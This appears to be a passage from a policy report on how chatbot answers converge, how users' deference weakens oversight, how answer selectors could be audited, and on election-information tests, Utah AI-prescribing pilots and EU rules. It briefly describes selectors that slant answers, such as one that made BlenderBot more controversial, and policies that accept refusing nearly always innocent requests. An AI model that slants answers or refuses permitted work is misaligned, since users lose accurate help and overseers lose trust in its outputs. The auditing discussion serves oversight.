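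These numbers are less striking than they seem, because any two responses to the same prompt share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Responses to unrelated prompts have a similarity of only about 0.1. For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, took pairs of responses from Jiang and colleagues' data that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8.

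Some convergence remains after this correction, since the original paper's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time. A river appeared in 80.5% of all responses and in 85.1% of those that offered only one metaphor. If a site showed three of these single-metaphor responses at random, all three would include a river about 62% of the time.

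Nobody yet knows whether people would be more original, because neither team has a usable set of human responses. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online but suspected that AI wrote most of the submissions. Also, the responses about time were among the least varied of those for their 12 topics.

Developers may be able to get more variety by changing the prompt, without involving the user. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for startling imagery or told them to avoid the obvious choice, the most common idea's share of the responses they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and the researchers didn't test whether the new metaphors were any good.

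For factual questions, similarity isn't a fault in itself, since every response should give the right answer if there is one. The trouble comes when responses share a wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions, and when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also gives the accuracy of three ways of using them:

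| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 90.5% |
| Majority vote of 15 models | 84.3% |
| Someone who always recognises a right answer among the 15 | 98.4% |

A lawyer who could spot the right answer might gain a lot from seeing all 15 answers, but a client who chose the most common one would do worse than if they had used the best model alone.

A second opinion from a related model is especially weak. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models agree more on wrong answers when they share a developer or an architecture, or are similar in size. When two related models from Meta were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time. They would have agreed a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the wrong options.

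Agreement between two answers is weaker evidence when a chatbot tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose, as an invented example, that its first answer is right 80% of the time, and that a second sample agrees with a right answer 90% of the time. If the second sample repeats a wrong answer only 10% of the time, two matching answers are right 97% of the time. If it repeats a wrong answer 60% of the time, matching answers are right 86% of the time, only slightly better than the 80% for a single answer. Disagreement is still a useful warning in that case, because the first answer is wrong half the time when the second differs from it, compared with 20% of the time overall.

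### Several views in one answer

If separate samples are too alike, a developer can ask the model to describe different views. Yamamoto (2024), in *Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction*, recruited 300 people in Japan and analysed the results of 282. Participants used a chatbot to form and write down an opinion on issues such as a carbon tax or charging for ambulances. The plain version just answered questions. A second added short summaries of a supporter's and an opponent's opinion. A third mentioned that supporters and opponents existed but left users to ask what they thought, and a fourth also provided links for asking about those views.

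| Chatbot | Time per issue | Questions asked | Share of possible perspectives in the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 567 seconds | 3.56 | 42.1% |
| Summaries of both sides | 532 seconds | 3.54 | 47.1% |
| Hint that both sides exist | 680 seconds | 4.27 | 47.0% |

The average number of perspectives was nearly identical with the hint and with the summaries, though only the hint produced a statistically significant increase over the plain chatbot. Yamamoto concludes that hinting encourages people to consider more views while supplying the summaries doesn't, but the averages don't support that contrast. The summaries may have worked just as well, and people who got them finished about two and a half minutes sooner.

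Either way, the gain was small. Each issue had four to six possible perspectives, so an increase of five percentage points is about a quarter of one perspective per person. The links increased the average number of questions to 4.96, but users typed only about two of these themselves.

A chatbot can also present its answer as uncertain, or decline to give one. Suppose a right answer gains the user B, a wrong one costs L, and declining leaves the user no better or worse off. If the user follows whatever the chatbot writes, answering is worthwhile when the chance p of being right satisfies:

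p > L / (L + B)

The threshold is 50% for film trivia if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and 90% for medical advice if wrong advice does nine times as much harm as right advice does good. When a model is below the threshold but its answer still contains something useful, a warning can help if it shows readers which part is doubtful, as the red highlighting did in Spatharioti and colleagues' car experiment.

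### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish principles on these choices. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to give balanced information on contested questions and generally not to volunteer opinions on the most divisive ones. One reason is that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Anthropic adds that copies of a model make highly correlated choices, so consistent mistakes compound.

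The constitution also recommends treating a response as a policy, by imagining everyone who might plausibly send a message and asking which way of responding would be best overall. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, gives similar advice in its 2025 versions. It accepts that this may occasionally mean refusing a request that is nearly always innocent, if the rare misuse would be serious enough.

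OpenAI asks its models to describe significant views fairly, but to give each one attention in proportion to its support and evidence. It also forbids them to steer users to pursue an agenda of their own. Its guidance on uncertainty ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order is sensible, but it doesn't settle when to hedge, which depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before.

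These documents describe what the companies want, and a model may not always behave that way. They also leave a good deal undecided, including whether a response, if it is a policy, should show everyone the same range of views or show different views to different people.

### The range of views or the distribution of opinion

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish three kinds of pluralistic model. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers in its response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in some population would. A steerably pluralistic model can adopt a particular perspective when asked.

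Suppose that 60% of people hold view A on a moral question, 30% hold B and 10% hold C, and that all three views are reasonable. An Overton-pluralistic chatbot would describe A, B and C to everyone. A distributionally pluralistic one would have:

p(A | x) = 0.6, p(B | x) = 0.3, p(C | x) = 0.1

Each user would then get a single view, and one in ten would see only C. The chatbot's answers would match public opinion exactly across all its users, but no user would learn from the response that people disagree.

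Matching the distribution is useful when a model stands in for a population, for example to predict survey results. It is a poor way to give advice, because the view each person hears depends on chance. On factual questions, it would also reproduce common mistakes. If 10% of people thought bed rest was best for back pain, 10% of users would get that advice.

Creative requests are a better case for giving different users different answers. If a chatbot offered everyone writing a poem about time the same three metaphors, each user would have a choice, but the poems might end up more alike than if each user had received one metaphor drawn from a wide range. Sorensen and colleagues report early evidence that standard alignment training can make a model's spread of answers less like that of a human population, which would reduce this kind of variety.

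Presenting the whole range still requires someone to decide which views are reasonable. A developer that leaves out C makes a choice about what all its users see, just as a selector does. The response also needs to show how much support each view has, or readers may assume that A and C are equally common.

### The cost of balance

When a question has a right answer, adding another view can do more harm than good. In the Nobel experiment, a dissenting passage reduced the rate at which people switched to the majority's answer from about 95% to about 70%, whether that answer was right or wrong. Suppose those rates applied to a chatbot whose main answer is right 95% of the time. Always adding a dissenting view would reduce the share of users who accept a wrong answer from 4.8% to 3.5%, but also reduce the share who accept a right one from 90% to 67%.

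That is a strong argument against treating every question as a debate. Anthropic's constitution warns against false balance and asks Claude to speak plainly where the evidence is clear. The difficult cases are when the model is confident but wrong, because it will then leave out the view the user needed.

Extra views also take time to read, which may be worthwhile when deciding about surgery but not when checking a film's running time. Copilot's pane mostly avoids this problem because it stays closed until the programmer asks for it. But people who don't suspect a mistake have little reason to open it. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT and then tried again with suggested follow-ups, such as asking it to explain why its answer might be wrong. They kept the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases.

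Many readers may also take in only the first line, which is where chatbot users paid the most attention, according to Chang and colleagues. Theta's answer about Brazil began with the wrong "yes" and gave the figures that refuted it later.

A developer can reduce this problem by having the model put the most important disagreement or exception in its first sentence. An answer about back pain could begin, "Keep moving if you can, but see a doctor promptly if your legs feel weak or numb."

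## What does this mean for oversight?

Companies, regulators and researchers learn about bad answers partly from the people who receive them. People who settle for the first answer report fewer mistakes, and a company can easily mistake the lack of complaints for a sign that its answers are good.

### When users don't object

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 people wrong advice about back pain. If 30% follow it, 700 reject it. If about 80% follow it, the rate in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, only about 200 reject it. If one in 50 of those who reject the advice tells the company that runs the chatbot, the company gets 14 reports in the first case and about four in the second. These reports are also harder to act on than complaints about a web page. People who read the same wrong page can all point to it, whereas each chatbot user may have received a differently worded answer in a private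 conversation.

A developer might take the absence of complaints as approval. Suppose that 10% of answers are wrong, that users also object to 5% of right answers (because they are too long, for instance), and that everyone who rejects an answer says so:

| | Users follow 30% of wrong answers | Users follow 80% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that users object to | 11.5% | 6.5% |
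| Share of answers that are wrong when nobody objects | 3.4% | 8.6% |

When users are more deferential, complaints fall by almost half, even though the answers are no better. The developer also learns very little when these users don't complain, since 8.6% of the answers they don't object to are wrong, compared with 10% of all answers.

In practice, users' silence is even less informative, because many people who reject an answer just leave. An update that made wrong answers more convincing would reduce complaints and look like an improvement. Developers could get a better signal by having experts check a random sample of conversations in which the user didn't object, without telling the experts how the user reacted.

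### The answers nobody sees

Anyone can use a search engine, open the eighth result and argue that it should have been first. The ranking formula is secret and few people look far down the list, but outsiders can at least compare the pages the engine ranked high with those it ranked lower.

An outsider sees only the answer a chatbot shows, not the candidates that were rejected. If the selector favoured answers recommending the company's own paid exercise programme for back pain, each answer could still be accurate, and the recommendation could seem natural to anyone who read it. Only someone who knew how many of the rejected candidates had left the programme out could see the bias.

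### What an audit would need

An auditor would need to see the candidates the selector chose from. For a random share of prompts, the company could keep every candidate, its score, the model version and a record of which answer the user saw. If 5% of the candidates are slanted but 10% of the answers shown are, the selector has doubled the rate. A selector that always picks a slanted answer when there is one raises a 5% rate to 9.75% with only two independent candidates and to 18.5% with four.

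The auditor would also need to know the selector's objective, meaning what its reward model learned to predict and from whose behaviour. This helps the auditor decide what to look for. For example, if a selector favours answers that get replies, the auditor might check for provocative answers, since BlenderBot became more controversial under such a selector although nobody had asked for controversy.

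Logs can show how a selector changes the answers, but not how it changes what people believe or do. To measure that, the company could show a small random group of users an unselected answer, such as the first one drawn, and compare them with everyone else. Agarwal and Sen could hide AI Overviews without Google's help because the Overviews appeared in the user's browser. A selector runs on the company's servers, so outsiders can't switch it off unless the company helps.

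Outsiders can send models the same prompts repeatedly to track changes in their answers. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) did this through the campaign season, and Fortune (2025) reported a total of about 16 million responses. After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, the models associated her more strongly with words such as "charismatic" and Donald Trump more strongly with "competent" and "trustworthy". The researchers caution that the change of candidate may not have caused these shifts.

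Repeated sampling can detect a change like this, but it tests the whole system at once, so it doesn't by itself show whether a new slant came from training, from the web pages a chatbot finds or from a selector. Hsu reported in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that answers can also differ between users, so a test from one account could miss what other people see. The academics in that article were still working out how to analyse such data rigorously.

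### How many answers does an auditor need?

Suppose a chatbot slants 5% of its answers about a ballot measure, and a selector doubles that to 10%. An auditor who can draw answers with and without the selector needs roughly this many of each:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.05 and p₂ is 0.10. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling. The required sample is 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 answers per group. On average, the auditor would find about 22 slanted answers without the selector and 43 with it.

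Other tests need more:

| What the auditor wants to detect | Answers per group |
|---|---|
| A rise from 5% to 10% on one prompt | 430 |
| The same, if judges mislabel 5% of neutral answers as slanted | 740 |
| The same rise on each of 100 prompts, with perfect labels | 1,030 per prompt |
| A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% on one prompt, with perfect labels | 23,500 |

The third test needs a stricter threshold because 100 separate tests at the usual threshold would produce about five false alarms even if the selector did nothing. It requires 206,000 answers in total.

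An outsider who can't switch the selector off can only sample answers it has selected. From 430 of those answers, they could estimate the rate at 10%, give or take about three percentage points, but they couldn't tell whether the selector was responsible. If the company revealed that the rate without selection was 5%, and that figure was right, about 185 answers would be enough to detect the doubling.

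### Privacy and cost

Chat logs contain details of people's illnesses, debts and family quarrels. Keeping rejected candidates would add to the privacy risk, since a candidate might include a guess about the user that the company never showed them. Auditors can avoid most of this risk by writing their own prompts and running them through the real selector. But invented prompts would miss problems that arise only with a user's history, so a full audit would probably also need a small sample of real conversations with identifying details removed.

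The comparison with an unselected answer also raises an ethical problem, because some users would get an answer the company expects to be worse. That is easier to justify for recipes than for questions about chest pain. For medical questions, an auditor could compare the logged candidates without showing the rejected ones to users.

Judging the answers may cost more than generating them. At 30 seconds each, a person would need about 1,700 hours to read 206,000 answers. An AI judge would be much cheaper, but it might miss the same slant that the selector misses. If the company normally generates only one answer per prompt, it also has to pay for the extra candidates, but it could generate them for one prompt in 10,000 and still collect plenty of data.

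### Testing chatbots on voting rules

Outside testers can do some of the checking that users don't. Voting rules are a good subject for these tests because they have right answers, and mistakes can make people lose their vote. They are also easy to get wrong because deadlines and polling places vary by state, county or precinct and change from one election to the next, as States United's *AI and Elections* points out.

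Before the November 2026 midterms, the US nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. The testers used Google's autocomplete suggestions, word for word, as their questions. By late October they had 151,872 answers about 63 close races, so an audit of 206,000 answers is feasible for a nonprofit.

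Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were wrong or outdated. She says 5.9% of answers could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If the sample had the same number of answers from each product, the other four averaged about 7%.

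Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). The nonprofit said it had found similar results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

Testers had already faced the problem behind Anthropic's objection in early 2024, when about 50 experts tested five models through developer interfaces. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that about half of the answers were judged inaccurate by a majority of raters. The test's organisers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that these interfaces don't always give the same answers as the public chatbots. Collecting thousands of answers is cheaper through a developer interface, but testers need to repeat at least some of the questions in the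 product that voters use.

The overall rate of 13.9% doesn't weight the products by how many voters use them, so it isn't the chance that a typical voter gets a wrong answer. It also doesn't show differences between languages. When testers asked the voting questions in Spanish, 32% of the responses were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% in English. The wider test included questions about attacks on Democratic candidates but not Republican ones, so it can't show whether the chatbots treat the two parties equally.

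Headline error rates depend heavily on what testers count. In May, the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of election answers from four chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). When Forum AI also counted bias and poor choice of sources, the failure rate was 90%. In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported on a study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. The two studies used different questions and standards, so their figures don't show a trend.

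Anthropic responded to the Forum AI study by asking for the underlying data, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). The request is fair, because a company can't correct or dispute a mistake it hasn't seen. But if testers publish every question, a company can fix those answers and leave similar ones wrong. Testers could publish half the questions and keep the rest for the next round.

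Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* for continuing tests so that the public and policymakers can have a say in how AI affects politics. One-off tests go out of date quickly when models change every few weeks. Even regular testing can only partly replace checking by users, since testers can't ask about every county's rules. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) notes that hostile actors can influence chatbots by targeting topics with little authoritative information. Testers who stick to popular questions may miss those topics.

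### When a doctor checks the answer

A professional could also check the answer before anyone acts on it, but professionals are subject to automation bias too. Even the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment showed it.

Utah is trying out a design in which professionals check less as an AI builds up a record. In autumn 2026, Nolla Health began a year-long pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

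1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it.
2. In a stage covering 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. After that, physicians review a sample every week.

The AI's choices are easier to audit than a chatbot's because it chooses from treatments approved in advance and can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne. An auditor can list every option, count how often the AI picks each one and ask physicians what they would have picked.

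Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. How reassuring that is depends on how they reviewed them. If physicians never reject a good recommendation, 96% agreement is consistent with very different error rates:

| Share of wrong recommendations that physicians approve | Share of recommendations that are wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Half | 8% |
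| 80% | 20% |

The figure would mean more if the clinicians had chosen a treatment before seeing the AI's choice. In the pilot's first stage, the company could have a second physician choose this way for some patients. It could also include a few recommendations that it knows are wrong, count how many the reviewer approves, and stop those before they reach any patient.

The American College of Physicians made a related point about an earlier Utah pilot, in which a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. It argued that agreement between the AI and its reviewers doesn't by itself show that the AI is safe to use alone. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, partly because the state hadn't consulted the board beforehand. The state refused because physicians were still approving every renewal.

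The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that when a physician and Doctronic's AI disagree, reviewers analyse the case and score its risk. That is sensible, but it misses cases in which the physician approves the AI's mistake. The state would be treating agreement as proof that the AI was right, much like a developer that treats a user's silence as approval. Reviewers could correct for this by also analysing a random sample of agreements.

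Later stages have a different weakness, which is that reviewers check only a sample of renewals. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objects that designs like these make human review "episodic rather than continuous". According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, Doctronic's physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then about 10% at random. If reviewers recognise half of the errors they see, they will find about one in 20 of the errors in those later renewals. The state can still use these checks to notice a rising error rate, but they protect few individual patients.

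The early stages are also too small to rule out rare harms. If Nolla's AI made no mistakes with its first 100 patients, its true error rate could still be as high as 3%. A serious reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 would have about a 61% chance of not appearing among the 500 patients in the second stage. Testing this small may be acceptable for mild acne, where a poor choice of cream usually does little damage, but it would be a weak basis for letting an AI prescribe blood thinners.

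The state's contract with Nolla adds protections that don't depend on a physician noticing a mistake. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla's terms of service can't exclude liability for medical harm from the AI's outputs, which gives the company a reason to look for errors that patients miss. Nolla may also share records with outside auditors vetted by the state if it removes identifying details. A similar arrangement could address much of the privacy objection to auditing chatbots.

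### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to override the system's output and stay aware that they may rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Awareness seems to be a modest safeguard. In Skitka's flight experiments, teaching students about the errors this bias causes reduced some but not others.

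The article has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Separate checks are important because Skitka's pairs, who worked together, did no better than individuals.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, Article 14 probably won't cover someone who asks a general chatbot about back pain, since a general chatbot isn't usually a high-risk system under the Act.

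Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems, the software that suggests content or decides its order. This rule probably doesn't cover a chatbot's single answer, because the Act treats search engines separately from platforms and defines recommender systems as something that platforms use. Article 38 requires very large search engines to offer an option without profiling for any recommender system they use, but it's unclear whether writing an answer counts as recommending.

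Even if Article 27 applied, it might not reveal much. A company could truthfully say that it favours answers users find helpful without disclosing how often its selector picks a flattering answer over an accurate one.

The Act's rules for very large services could matter more. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that ChatGPT now counts as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with additional duties, including assessing and reducing risks to health, elections and fundamental rights. It will also have to undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data.

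It is unsettled how far this applies to ordinary chats. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the Commission considers ChatGPT a hybrid service. The duties clearly cover its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but in many chats ChatGPT never searches the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. That seems the better reading here, since users see both kinds of answer in the same window and may not notice whether ChatGPT searched.

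Researchers whom regulators have vetted can request data to study these risks, and the group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate Google's AI Overviews. Vetted researchers could ask OpenAI for rejected candidates, but OpenAI can't hand over answers it never generated or didn't keep, and the Act doesn't explicitly require companies to create the records that an audit of selection would need. Other researchers are entitled only to data publicly accessible on the interface, which excludes rejected answers.

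### Is it worth auditing ordinary answers?

Critics of this approach could reasonably ask what people would do without chatbots. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most voters won't spend hours researching their options at a county office. He said that a year earlier he would have recommended an internet search over a chatbot, but AI tools had become more accurate. On this view, companies should focus on making answers more accurate on average and reserve human checks for decisions such as prescriptions.

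Some tests support the optimists. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories roughly three-quarters of the time. One expert told NPR that a teacher whose students did as well with a search engine "would be ecstatic". Another pointed out that search engines were never neutral either.

Accuracy also helps users who never check anything. Halving the error rate prevents as many accepted errors as halving the share of wrong answers that users accept, and the experiments suggest that it is hard to get users to reject more wrong answers. For film running times and most other simple facts, the critics are probably right that auditing how answers are selected would waste money.

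But average accuracy doesn't measure slant. Two chatbots might both be right 95% of the time, while one makes scattered mistakes and the other makes only mistakes that favour one candidate. An answer can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the main argument for one side. Averages can also hide weak spots. In the midterm test, 5.1% of all answers had a clear factual error, but Claude was wrong or outdated on a third of voting questions.

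A sensible compromise would be to audit how answers are selected for a list of subjects where a slant or an error could do serious harm, such as medicine, voting and personal finance. The audit would need to choose questions by subject rather than by how serious they sound. "My lower back has been sore for a week" sounds routine and usually is, but some people who type it need a doctor.
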